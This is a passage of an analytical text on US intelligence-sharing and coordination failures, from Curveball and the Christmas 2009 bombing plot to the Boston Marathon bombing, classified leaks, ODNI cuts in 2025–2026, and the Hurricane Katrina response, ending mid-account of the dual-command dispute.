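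Poor analysis explains better than politics why the agencies believed Iraq had the weapons, but politics may help explain why so few people rechecked the evidence at the end. The day before Powell's speech, the official who had met Curveball objected in writing to the use of his claims. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, a CIA manager replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had said.

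### How sharing spread the error

Before September 11, the CIA failed to send the FBI an accurate report about a visa, which showed the danger of sharing too little intelligence. But wide sharing can also spread false intelligence, as it did before the Iraq war, when the DIA sent the whole intelligence community dozens of Curveball's false reports about mobile laboratories.

Repetition made the reports look stronger than they were. A hundred independent reports, each only 10 percent more likely to appear if Iraq had mobile laboratories than if it did not, would raise even odds that it had them to nearly 14,000 to 1. But a hundred reports from one man provide little more evidence than a single report, as in the earlier example of three agencies relying on one informant. The Commission noticed the same effect in the President's Daily Brief, the president's short morning intelligence summary,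 where a "daily drumbeat" of articles seemed to confirm a claim even when they all came from the same source.

A correction also has to reach everyone who saw the original. The DIA had distributed reports from another source and later found that he was a fabricator. His information still went into the October 2002 estimate, and into Powell's speech almost a year after he was officially exposed. The agencies had no uniform rule requiring the issuer of a report to recall or reissue it when the source proved false. The *Case Study* chapter concludes that such a rule could have prevented this mistake. It would not have kept Curveball's information out of the speech, because the CIA did not withdraw his reports until 2004.

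## What the post-9/11 reorganizations changed

In 2002 Congress merged much of domestic security into one department. In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission described warnings that agencies had failed to share with one another, and the Senate Intelligence Committee described false reports on Iraq that agencies had readily shared. That December Congress put a single official over all the intelligence agencies. Since these changes, agencies have passed on suspects' names much faster than they did in 2000. The best-documented failures have mostly come later in the process, when officials had the information and nobody followed it up.

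### The Department of Homeland Security

President Bush at first opposed creating a department of homeland security, then proposed one in June 2002. The Homeland Security Act, which he signed that November, moved 22 agencies with about 170,000 employees into the new department. The agencies included the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Secret Service, the new agency that screens airline passengers, and FEMA, the federal disaster agency.

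The merger put 22 bodies under one secretary, who could settle disputes between them that would once have gone to the White House. Most of the boundaries between these bodies hardly matter, since the Secret Service, for example, has little business with the animal disease laboratory that joined the department alongside it. The merger left out the CIA, the FBI and the State Department, so it did not change the boundaries that did the most damage in the Mihdhar case, which lay between the CIA and the other two and within the FBI.

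The Act also made the department responsible for analyzing terrorist threats to the country. Two months after signing it, before most of the department's component agencies had joined, Bush announced a separate Terrorist Threat Integration Center under the CIA director. The center opened that May and took over much of the analysis.

### The Director of National Intelligence

Before 2004 the CIA director was also supposed to lead the other intelligence agencies, but had little power over them. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 gave that task to a new Director of National Intelligence, who advises the president, sets priorities for collection and analysis, and draws up the national intelligence budget.

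About 80 percent of intelligence spending at the time went to agencies inside the Defense Department. The Act let the director move money out of an agency over its department's objection only if the year's total stayed below both $150 million and 5 percent of the agency's funds. These limits protected the largest agencies most, since an agency with $1 billion could lose just under 5 percent of its budget, while one with $10 billion could lose just under 1.5 percent. The director could also move up to 100 people to a new intelligence center in its first year, but other transfers had to follow procedures worked out with the agency heads.

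The Pentagon helped set these limits. In October 2004 General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Duncan Hunter, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, that money for the Defense Department's intelligence agencies should keep passing through the defense secretary. Hunter then held up the bill until negotiators added a clause protecting the legal responsibilities of department heads. He had a serious argument, because troops in battle depend on satellites and intercepted messages and cannot wait while two officials argue over who controls them. But the episode also fits Zegart's account of how such agencies are created.

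The director of national intelligence soon proved to have limited power over the CIA. In 2009 Dennis Blair, the third person to hold the post, claimed the right to choose the senior American intelligence representative in each foreign country, a role that had belonged to the CIA's station chiefs. The CIA resisted, the White House sided with it, and Blair left the next year. A less prominent reform, modeled on Goldwater–Nichols, required intelligence staff to serve a tour outside their own agency before being promoted to the senior ranks.

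### The counterterrorism center and its local counterparts

The 2004 Act also gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which had replaced the threat integration center. Congress made it the government's "primary organization" for analyzing and integrating intelligence on terrorism, and its "central and shared knowledge bank" on suspects. Many of its staff are on loan from other agencies. It can plan counterterrorism operations but not direct them.

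NCTC keeps a large classified database of people with possible links to terrorism. A smaller list drawn from it, the terrorist watchlist, reaches border officers, visa officials and airline screeners. This was an improvement on the situation in 2003, when GAO found nine federal agencies keeping twelve separate lists.

Joint terrorism task forces and fusion centers connect this system to the police at the local level. The task forces are FBI-led investigative squads that include members of local police and other federal agencies. The FBI had 35 of them before the attacks and more than 100 a few years later. States and cities run the fusion centers, with some federal funding, to share information among police, other local agencies and the federal government. There were more than 70 fusion centers by 2012.

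### The Christmas 2009 airliner plot

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb in his underwear as Northwest Flight 253 descended toward Detroit. The bomb burned but did not properly explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him. The month before, his father had warned officials at the American embassy in Nigeria about him. Embassy staff recommended putting him on the No Fly List. Officials at the CIA and NCTC decided they had enough evidence to enter him in the large database but not enough to put him on any watchlist.

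The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists fourteen points of failure. Two of them concern screening. The State Department left the attacker's visa valid, and he was not on any watchlist.

Four are mainly failures to pass on information. Reports did not reach some parts of the CIA, and the CIA did not distribute a key report until after the attack. The NSA did not nominate him for the database because it had only partly identified him. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports in the bureau's own systems because her computer profile was set up incorrectly.

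Seven more points concern what people did with information they had or could have found. A CIA division did not search other databases, and a CIA counterterrorism office ran too narrow a search on his name. Analysts at the CIA and NCTC failed to connect the reports. NCTC's watchlisting office did no research of its own, the NSA passed up chances to collect more, and analysts were concentrating on threats to American interests in Yemen. The remaining point involves both faults, because analysts did not connect some reports or make sure that others received them.

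Blair told Congress that this was a failure to understand intelligence, rather than a failure to collect or share it, as in 2001. The 9/11 Commission's two former chairs agreed in testimony quoted in ASIS's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010). Two Republican senators, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, disagreed and said that some of the same errors had preceded September 11. The list of failures mostly supports Blair, but he went too far, since the CIA had held a key report that analysts elsewhere could have used. There is little sign of rivalry. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found "no intent to limit access" to the reports that failed to reach parts of the CIA.

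More worryingly, NCTC told the senators that "no one entity" had sole responsibility for connecting separate pieces of intelligence, although Congress had created the center largely for that purpose. Its daily threat report covered only the most serious threats, and no single office there examined the rest. Chambliss and Burr valued having several agencies look at the same material, but wanted one of them to be accountable for the result. Both the CIA and NCTC had access to all the relevant reports on Abdulmutallab, but analysts at both were preoccupied with Yemen, so having a second agency with access provided no protection.

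Intelligence officials said that these reports were among thousands, and that other threats had looked more pressing. NCTC could not follow every lead, and it relied on analysts' memories to link material in separate databases. It later set up a team to pursue leads "thoroughly and exhaustively", according to the Daily Herald, but the director's office warned that barriers to sharing information remained.

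### The Boston Marathon bombing

On April 15, 2013, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev set off bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and wounding more than 260. Russia's security service had warned the FBI about Tamerlan in March 2011, saying that he followed radical Islam and was preparing to join underground groups in Dagestan and Chechnya. Its memo gave two wrong dates of birth, and the FBI's translation spelled his surname "Tsarnayev".

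An FBI agent on the Boston task force corrected both details, searched databases, and interviewed Tamerlan and his parents. He did not contact the local police, visit Tamerlan's mosque, or speak to his wife or a former girlfriend he had been arrested for assaulting. The FBI found no link to terrorism and closed the case that June. It asked Russia twice for more information, but investigators found no sign of a reply before the bombing. Russia withheld some of what it knew until after the attack, according to *Russia withheld intel before Boston attack*, an Associated Press story in the Washington Examiner.

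In September 2011 the Russians gave the CIA much the same warning about Tamerlan. By October 19 the CIA had sent it to NCTC for watchlisting, and to the FBI, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. In 2000 and 2001, the CIA took about twenty months to request a watchlist entry for Mihdhar. The faster referral is the best evidence that the reforms changed behavior, although the watchlist entries repeated the Russians' errors about Tamerlan's name and age.

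The weak point was inside the Boston task force. When Tamerlan booked a flight to Russia in January 2012, the system alerted a customs officer who sat on the task force with the FBI agent. The officer said he usually passed on such alerts by email, in conversation or on a sticky note, but neither man could remember whether the officer had passed on this one. The inspectors general of the CIA, the intelligence community, and the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security reviewed the case together and concluded that the agent had probably heard about the trip (OIG 2014).

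The agent said he would have done nothing differently. His supervisor said he would probably have reopened the case, and the FBI's representative in Moscow called the trip "huge". By the time Tamerlan came back in July, his record no longer appeared on the screens of the officers who first meet arriving passengers, so nobody pulled him aside for questioning. In October 2012 an immigration officer handling his citizenship application asked the FBI agent about him. The agent relied on a closed file and replied that there was no national security concern.

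The FBI knew of no documents about Tamerlan that it had given to state or local police before the bombing. State and local officers on the task force could have read the assessment of him in the FBI's computer system, but only if they had searched for it. The Department of Homeland Security's officers at the Massachusetts fusion centers received nothing about him. Boston's police commissioner, Edward Davis, later told Congress that his department had not known of the Russian warning, but he could not say that his officers would have reached a different conclusion from the FBI's.

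OIG found that the agencies "generally shared information and followed procedures appropriately" and saw no basis for broad changes, but it recommended that the FBI tell local representatives whenever it assesses someone in their area. More sharing could also have hurt, because NCTC might have taken Tamerlan off the watchlist if it had learned that Boston had closed its assessment. An FBI-led unit that tracks suspected terrorists noticed the closure in December 2011 but did not tell NCTC.

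### What the fusion centers produced

In October 2012 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of a two-year examination of fusion centers. According to the summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012), the fusion center effort had threatened civil liberties "while doing little to combat terrorism".

The subcommittee's staff reviewed 610 draft reports that federal officers at the centers had filed over thirteen months in 2009 and 2010. The Department of Homeland Security never published 188 of them, in some cases because of privacy concerns. Of the 386 unclassified reports it did publish, 94 had some connection to terrorism. More than a quarter of those 94 appeared to duplicate the work of a faster FBI system, and one repeated material from a Justice Department press release that was already months old. The staff found no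 report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped stop an active plot. The department could not say what it had spent on the centers, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

Officials credited fusion centers with helping to uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, but that investigation began with federal intelligence, and the Colorado fusion center supported it afterwards. The full Senate committee also rejected its subcommittee's findings, saying that fusion centers had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases" (Dansky, 2012).

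The defenders' better argument is that fusion centers do more than send reports to Washington. A center that helps two police departments notice they are chasing the same burglar is useful, and the subcommittee's count would not include that work. But Congress funded the centers to help counter terrorism, and on that subject the subcommittee had stronger evidence, because it had examined the reports themselves while its critics mostly offered examples.

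### Crediting reform for attacks that did not happen

The United States has had no attack on the scale of September 11 since 2001, but this is only weak evidence that the reforms worked. Suppose that such attacks occur at random, that without the reforms they would come on average once every 25 years, and that the reforms cut that rate in half. The chance of 25 years without one would be about 37 percent without the reforms and 61 percent with them. Someone who began with even odds that the reforms had worked would therefore raise that probability to about 62 percent.

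Other changes may also deserve credit, including locked cockpit doors, the war against al-Qaeda's leadership and passengers who fight back. Luck helped too, since Abdulmutallab got past every check but his bomb failed. Narrower measures are more informative because an auditor can track how long a name takes to reach the watchlist, or how often an analyst can open another agency's reports, without guessing what terrorists would otherwise have done.

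### Seams that moved, and Congress's share

Critics of the 2002 merger say it moved the divisions between agencies instead of removing them. For example, the old Immigration and Naturalization Service had guarded the border, inspected arrivals, investigated offenses inside the country and handled applications for citizenship. The new department gave the work at the border to one agency, investigations to another and applications to a third. Travelers no longer faced separate customs and immigration inspectors, but inspectors and investigators who had once worked for the same agency now worked for different ones.

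The usual reply is that any organization so large has internal boundaries, and that a secretary can at least overrule two quarreling agencies in one department. This is persuasive for disputes, but much less so for failures that nobody notices, because someone has to notice a problem before it can reach a secretary. A secretary would never have learned, for example, of a sticky note that may or may not have reached a desk in Boston.

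Congress did not reorganize its committees to match the new Department of Homeland Security. Both chambers created homeland security committees, but older committees kept jurisdiction over areas such as immigration and the Coast Guard. The 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees, and later counts passed 100. If each of the 88 asked for only two hearings or briefings a year, the department would have to prepare for more than three a week.

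Some of this divided oversight is defensible. The department also rescues boaters and collects import duties, and members who have followed the Coast Guard for years know things that a new committee would not. Several overseers may also catch what one friendly committee would miss. But those advantages hardly require 88 overseers, and the simplest explanation for why the number did not fall is that committee chairs also protect their jurisdictions.

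### Cutting the director's office, 2025–2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had about 2,000 employees when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. That August its director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a reorganization. She called the office "bloated and inefficient" and accused the intelligence agencies of leaks and of using intelligence for political ends. ODNI (2025) promised to shrink by more than 40 percent by the end of September and to save over $700 million a year. The accompanying *Fact Sheet* put the cut at nearly 50 percent, while the headcounts in Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025) work out to about 35 percent.

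Gabbard folded three centers, on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and biosecurity, and cyber threats, into other parts of the office. The stated reason in each case was that other staff in the office already followed the subject. She also alleged that the influence center had been used to justify censorship. The argument about duplication has some force, because a coordinating office should probably not duplicate all the work it coordinates. But the savings from the three centers and from closing the office's university come to about $86 million, roughly an eighth of the promised total. The fact sheet also does not address whether a second team might catch what the first one misses.

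Gabbard left in June 2026. Trump, who had called the office unnecessary or too big, named Bill Pulte acting director, though Pulte had no background in national security. Pulte first cut 51 people, 45 of whom returned to the agencies that had lent them. A source quoted in CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) said that they had no tasks or outdated ones. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* that within days the cuts had reached the part of the office that coordinates the agencies. In July, Pulte described a third round as removing "redundant, or non-critical, personnel", according to The Straits Times' *US acting spy chief announces new round of staff reductions* (2026). Two more rounds followed that month.

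Jay Clayton, whom the Senate confirmed in July by 51 votes to 47, has partly reversed course. He wants the office to return to "traditional" work such as coordinating the 18 intelligence agencies, according to a New York Times report summarized in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). By November the staff had fallen below 1,000, and Clayton was asking some of those sent home to come back, according to NBC News reporting relayed in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026). He started with the staff on loan from other agencies, which makes sense because an officer from the NSA knows whom to call there. It is less certain that they will return, since an ambitious officer who has watched colleagues lose a joint posting overnight has a new reason to stay in the home agency.

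NBC's sources also described turf wars with the CIA and the FBI during these months. The FBI had opposed a House proposal to give the director the lead in counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies. In late November Clayton, who was already leading an AI task force, took on another coordinating job as interim head of the White House cyber office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Giving one person all three roles removes some chances for dispute but leaves less time for each, and the director's office now has fewer than half the staff it had two years earlier.

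## Sharing widely against keeping secrets

After 2001 the US government gave many more officials access to secret information, so one disloyal official could expose much more of it. In 2010 an Army private in Iraq copied about 250,000 State Department cables from a military network and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. The department then cut off that network's access to its cables, which also shut out people with legitimate reasons to read them. Poor supervision contributed at least as much to the best-known leaks since 2010 as the number of people with access did.

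### What compartmentation protects

A security clearance means that investigators have judged a person trustworthy. To read a particular secret, the person is also supposed to need it for a task. For the most sensitive material, agencies add compartmentation, which restricts it to named people or programs. (The wall, by contrast, was a legal barrier.)

Compartmentation limits the damage from any one betrayal. If every officer in a spy service knows the names of all 100 of its informants, one traitor can expose them all. If each officer knows only five, one traitor exposes five, and the service has a short list of suspects when those five disappear. Compartmentation also protects methods. A target who learns that someone is reading his messages will stop sending them, and the service loses every future report from that source as well as the one that leaked.

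Removing an informant's name from a report may not be enough to protect their identity. The Jamestown Foundation's *The 9/11 Commission Report*, a former CIA officer's reply to the Commission, gives the example of a report that cites a prime minister's private medical records. Only a few people, perhaps only one doctor, could have supplied them. Protecting sources is a sound reason to withhold information, even if an agency also has selfish ones. But it applies much less to a fact like Khalid al-Mihdhar's US visa, which another American agency had issued.

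### The State Department's cables

The 9/11 Commission thought the old rules rested on Cold War assumptions about the danger of disclosure. Officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The Commission wanted agencies to replace "need to know" with "need to share" and to stop feeling that they owned the information they collected.

According to Courthouse News, a program began in 2003 to bring State Department cables, the formal messages between embassies and Washington, to "the war fighter." It later became a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had asked for the cables and paid for the work. The database was available on SIPRNet, the military's worldwide network for information classified up to Secret, which hundreds of thousands of people could use.

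Chelsea Manning, then known as Bradley, provided intelligence support to military operations in Iraq. At a March 2011 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, published as *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), Senator Susan Collins asked why Manning could read cables about countries that had nothing to do with the job. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, replied that his department could not decide which lieutenant in 65 agencies needed which cable, so each agency had to control its own people's access. Thomas Ferguson, a Pentagon intelligence official, said that SIPRNet users could open anything on the network that had no password.

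Both answers were reasonable, but together they show a gap in how the two departments controlled access. The State Department relied on the Defense Department to decide who could read the material, and the Defense Department gave access to everyone on the network.

Controls on copying were just as weak. Many agencies in the United States had closed their computers' ports years earlier, but commanders in the war zone left them open so that troops could move information quickly, including to allies. The military had blocked thumb drives, so Manning used compact discs. Software to detect unusual activity was on about 40 percent of systems in the continental United States and was not available in the war zone. Collins pointed out that her credit card company noticed odd charges almost instantly, while the military had missed more than 250,000 downloads in under two months. Federal News Network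 reported that the database could not detect unauthorized downloading either.

The State Department cut the connection in late November 2010. A spokesman said it had been "temporarily severed", according to Space War's *US State Dept limits military access to its database*, but it was still cut at the time of the March hearing. Kennedy (2011) said in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* that the database remained available on a more restricted intelligence network. The department also kept sending cables directly to more than 65 agencies, based on the subjects each had requested.

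The department sent 2.4 million cables through those direct channels while it was posting some 250,000 to the SIPRNet database, and WikiLeaks did not get everything, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011) noted. One leaker's case is limited evidence, but it suggests that sending many cables to many agencies is safer than putting them in one place where any user can search and copy them all.

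Kennedy told the senators that the department was sharing as much as before. It was sending as many cables, but that count would not show whether soldiers had lost the ability to search for them, or whether mistakes had followed.

The Defense Department took a narrower approach, disabling copying on about 88 percent of its SIPRNet computers and requiring two people to be present when anyone copied from the rest. It also began issuing identity cards that would eventually let it limit each user to the information needed for the job. Collins supported such limits but warned that defining jobs too narrowly would bring back the old stovepipes.

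### Snowden and Teixeira

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had worked as a system administrator, disclosed the agency's surveillance of phone and internet communications. Administrators need broad access to computers but don't need to know the secrets stored on them, so rules about who needs to read a document do little to restrain them. The NSA's director responded with a two-person rule for administrators, much like the military's rule for copying.

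Jack Teixeira, who posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord, was an IT specialist in an Air National Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts. After his arrest in 2023, the Air Force described clearance and need to know as "two fundamentally distinct concepts", according to Defense One (2023), but his unit had not kept them distinct. Its members failed to act properly after at least four security incidents, CBS News reported, and the Air Force disciplined 15 people.

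The reforms after Teixeira's leak included checking whether a person with a clearance needs particular information, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. This check was already supposed to be required. Teixeira's colleagues had noticed his behavior, so a supervisor willing to take away his access might have helped more than further limiting who could read the information.

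### How the risk grows with the number of readers

Suppose that each of n readers has the same probability p of leaking a secret in a given year, and that they act independently. Each keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, the chance of a leak is about 0.5 percent with 5,000 readers and 39 percent with 500,000.

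The true value of p is unknown, but *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated it from three scandals that insiders had exposed. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, came from Snowden's disclosures and the NSA's staff of 30,000. The highest, from faulty forensic work at the FBI, was 60 times greater. At 4 in a million, the chance of a leak rises to about 2 percent with 5,000 readers and 86 percent with 500,000.

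Grimes meant these as minimum estimates, because he counted employees who probably knew nothing about the secret. But he also chose secrets that had come out, and all three involved conduct that someone felt a duty to expose. An ordinary report on a foreign army gives its readers less reason to leak it. The formula is more useful for comparing access rules than for predicting leaks.

It also assigns no value to sharing. Suppose a leak would do 1,000 times as much harm as the report would do good for someone who needed it. With p at one in a million, adding a reader is worthwhile if there is more than a 1-in-1,000 chance that this person will need it. If a leak would do only ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. A routine cable can therefore go to thousands of people, while an informant's name should go to very few. But the reader who most needs a report may be someone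 nobody thought of, like the Minneapolis agents who could have used the Phoenix memo in August 2001.

Readers also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose that 500 of the 500,000 readers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking, and the others each have a 1-in-10-million chance. The overall chance of a leak is about 42 percent. Removing the 500 would cut it to about 5 percent, roughly the same as removing 450,000 readers at random. This is a strong argument for watching readers' behavior before cutting off whole organizations, provided that supervisors can recognize the risky few.

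Very senior officials may also mishandle secrets. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to send the times of American air strikes in Yemen two to four hours beforehand. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon IG's Findings on Signalgate* quotes the finding that this risked harm to the mission and to American personnel. Limiting the information to fewer people would not have helped, because the defense secretary would still have had access.

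Secrets can also get out without any reader leaking them. According to Bordoloi (2026), intruders broke into the Homeland Security Information Network in about May or June 2026. Federal, state, local and private users share sensitive but unclassified material on the network. That November, Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of a breach in a system that the CIA and the intelligence director's office used to analyze public information. Officials said that classified material was safe. But unclassified data can be revealing when combined, which is also why agencies gain by pooling their clues.

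### Ways to share with less risk

*Access logs* record who opened which document. The 9/11 Commission recommended them in 2004 as part of its plan for wider sharing, and a 2007 law required military and intelligence agencies to be able to audit their systems. If the military had been monitoring downloads in Iraq, it could probably have stopped Manning early without taking access away from legitimate users.

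Logs seem to work better for catching leakers than for preventing leaks. On October 17, 2024, Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed two Top Secret documents about a US ally's planned military action. They were on social media by the next day. The FBI traced the download to his workstation, the Turkish news site Harici reported. A grand jury indicted him within three weeks of the leak, and in June 2025 a court sentenced him to 37 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison*. Quick punishment may deter others, but the ally, Israel, had already delayed its strike on Iran because of the leak, according to prosecutors cited by the news agency JNS.

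Agencies also have to review their access logs. In March 2023 a contractor trying to fix a warning banner accidentally opened the restricted intelligence section of the Homeland Security Information Network to every user of the network. The error lasted eight weeks, until staff studying customer usage noticed it by chance. The inquiry attached to Wainstein (2024), *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03*, later established that unauthorized users had viewed 439 intelligence products 1,525 times but had been unable to download any.

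A lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice told Security Magazine that the error "raises questions about how seriously they take information security". The criticism is fair, but government users accounted for 63 percent of the views, and most of them could have applied for access. Some were probably just curious, while others may have been readers nobody had foreseen, whom a restrictive membership rule keeps out.

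GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) found that the Pentagon agency that checks how contractors handle classified information was carrying out less than 40 percent of its required inspections. That makes it hard to interpret the 815 security violations the agency recorded in fiscal 2025.

*Releasing content without sources* lets agencies share a report more widely while restricting the details of how they got it. The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to write each report in its most shareable form first and keep the source separate. Intelligence agencies already do something similar with "tearlines", marks in a report below which the text is safe for a wider audience. There is little public evidence on how well this works. Removing the source cannot help when the content identifies it, as with the prime minister's medical records. It can also hide that many reports come from one person, which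 is how Curveball's stories came to look so well supported. Giving each source a consistent code would reduce that danger, but it would also help an enemy connect the reports.

*Searchable pointers* tell an analyst that a report exists without showing what it contains. Intelligence agencies adopted this idea in January 2009 through *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information within the Intelligence Community*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An analyst with a clearance and a relevant assignment can find another agency's report and ask for it. The other agency must normally presume that the analyst needs to know what the report contains. It can refuse if specific facts show that the risk of sharing the report significantly outweighs the analyst's need, or if the law forbids release. It must explain a refusal in writing, and the analyst can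 appeal as far as the director of national intelligence. Agency heads can ask to hide a report completely if revealing its existence would endanger a source.

The directive shifts the burden of proof from the person requesting a report to the agency refusing it, which is right for most reports. Kennedy described a similar plan for the State Department's cables, in which users would search subject lines and then request the text through their own agencies. Under that plan, someone in Manning's position could have copied the subject lines but not the cables. Both systems still depend on people searching, though, and the directive had been in force for eleven months when analysts failed to connect the reports on Abdulmutallab.

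A liaison officer knows what colleagues elsewhere need and can add very little risk of leaks, because the host agency admits only one person. At the 2011 hearing, Senator Joseph Lieberman credited several counterterrorism successes to information sharing, including specialists from different agencies working in the same place, but he offered no comparison with cases in which they worked separately. Liaison officers had mixed results before September 11. The CIA officer posted to the FBI helped uncover Mihdhar's visa in 2001, but the FBI agent posted to the CIA could not send his draft without a supervisor's permission.

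## Federal, state and local authorities after Hurricane Katrina

Most of the agencies in the earlier cases answered to one president, who could have ordered them to cooperate. A president has much less power over a governor. When Hurricane Katrina hit Louisiana and Mississippi on August 29, 2005, President George W. Bush commanded the federal troops and each governor commanded the state's troops. Bush and Governor Kathleen Blanco of Louisiana disagreed for part of the first week about whether one officer should command both forces. Flooded command posts, missing buses and poor preparation probably did more harm than this widely publicized dispute.

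### How disaster law works, and when it fails

Under US disaster law, local authorities respond first. If they can't cope, they turn to the state, whose governor can call out the National Guard (the state's part-time military force) or borrow help from other states. If the state can't cope either, the governor asks the president to release federal money and aid by issuing a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. FEMA then coordinates the federal agencies. The system suits ordinary disasters because a mayor knows which roads flood and most storms don't require federal help.

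FEMA can assign tasks to other federal agencies, but the Defense Department treats these assignments as requests. According to *Military Operations*, a chapter of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's 2006 report on Katrina, the department argued that putting a FEMA official in its chain of command would violate the Goldwater–Nichols Act, which had brought the armed services together. The department's normal process for accepting a FEMA assignment had 21 steps.

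The system depended on local officials to request help. A town's request for troops was supposed to go to the state, then to FEMA, then to the Defense Department. If each of the three handovers worked 95 percent of the time, about 86 percent of requests would get through. If a flood cut the first handover's success rate to 10 percent, only about 9 percent would get through, and improving the other two could not raise that above 10 percent.

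Katrina severely disrupted local government, the first level of disaster response. The House select committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) describes how the storm ruined every public building in Waveland, Mississippi, and how flooding drove New Orleans officials from their emergency center, the police from their headquarters and the Louisiana National Guard from its base. Louisiana's parishes, its equivalent of counties, held a conference call with the state on the morning of landfall and could not hold another for 11 days.

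The federal response plan had an annex for catastrophes under which the federal government would send help without waiting for requests, but Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, never activated it.

### The week of the storm

Officials had plenty of warning. A planning exercise called Hurricane Pam had predicted the flooding of New Orleans, and by August 26 forecasters had alerted FEMA to Katrina's potential. Bush declared emergencies before landfall, so federal aid did not have to wait for his signature. Mayor Ray Nagin did not order a mandatory evacuation until Sunday morning, about a day before the storm arrived, because his staff were still working out the details. Most people who had cars and wanted to leave got out. The city had not arranged transport for the rest, and city, state and federal officials had failed to secure drivers, though the city had raised the need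 more than a month earlier.

Congress had told the Army Corps of Engineers to build the levees, while Louisiana law made local levee boards responsible for flood protection. The Senate committee's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) found that confusion over these duties had led to poor inspection and maintenance. The Orleans board mowed the grass but had no engineers able to judge whether the walls would hold. It also gave time and money to casinos, restaurants and a karate club.

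Chertoff waited until 36 hours after landfall to name a Principal Federal Official to oversee the federal response. He chose Michael Brown, FEMA's director, who disliked the department's response plan and had resented FEMA's position since the agency joined the department in 2003. Brown deliberately bypassed Chertoff and reported to the White House, which is the best evidence of rivalry in the federal response. Brown also had a real grievance, since he had told White House officials several times that FEMA lacked money and staff, according to additional views in *Hurricane Katrina*.

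At the Superdome, the stadium where thousands took shelter, Guard officers and police each said the other was in charge. A FEMA official and a Guard officer spent Tuesday night planning a helicopter evacuation, which they expected to take 30 hours. On Wednesday morning the state's Guard commander, Major General Bennett Landreneau, told his officers to stop planning because the active-duty Army would take over. The FEMA official thought this delayed the evacuation by 24 hours. The House committee accepted his account, but the Guard general at the Superdome remembered the order differently. He told Senate investigators that the job was his until someone relieved him, and that "no one else ever stepped up to the plate".

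People also gathered at the city's Convention Center, where no agency even tried to take charge until Friday, September 2.

Over the next week, the federal government had three competing commands. FEMA's coordinating officer worked with the state in Baton Rouge and was the only one who could commit federal money. Coast Guard Admiral Thad Allen, who replaced Brown as Principal Federal Official, ran a separate operation in New Orleans. Lieutenant General Russel Honoré commanded the active-duty troops and took requests directly from parishes. An exercise that April had already exposed confusion between the roles of coordinating officer and Principal Federal Official. The Department of Homeland Security eventually gave both to Allen.

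Some of this duplication did little harm. The Coast Guard and the National Guard ran separate helicopter rescues, and the Coast Guard officer in charge of its flights thought this was a good way to divide the work. The Coast Guard rescued more than 33,000 people. But rescuers from different agencies had no common plan for where to take survivors, and left some on dry ground for days without food or water.

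### Who would command the troops

On the day of landfall, Blanco told Bush, "We need everything you've got." She later asked for 40,000 troops but didn't make clear whether she meant National Guard or active-duty soldiers. Her staff and commanders requested them through several channels, and nobody coordinated the answers.

The difference mattered because a governor can use the Guard as police. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from enforcing the law, and the ban usually covers Guard troops the president has taken into federal service, or "federalized". The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops to suppress serious disorder, even over a governor's objection.

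On Wednesday, August 31, William Lokey, FEMA's coordinating officer, suggested to Brown that they "federalize" the response, but he later admitted, "I don't exactly know what I meant." Brown, who took the idea to the White House, meant invoking the Insurrection Act. Blanco had told Bush that afternoon that she wanted federal help without giving up command of the Guard. She soon asked Lokey, "What's this about you taking over my disaster?"

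On Friday, Pentagon officials discussed using the Insurrection Act to take control of the Guard. Before the storm, Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer had suggested having a proclamation ready. The case for invoking the Act rested partly on reports of shootings and looting, some of which were false rumors that New Orleans officials had repeated to reporters. Bush did not invoke the Act.

Late that night the White House instead faxed Blanco a proposal to make Honoré a "dual-hat" commander, who would lead the Louisiana Guard on her behalf and the federal troops on Bush's. The federal government and several states had used such commanders at the 2004 political conventions, but those commanders were Guard officers, and Honoré was a regular Army general.

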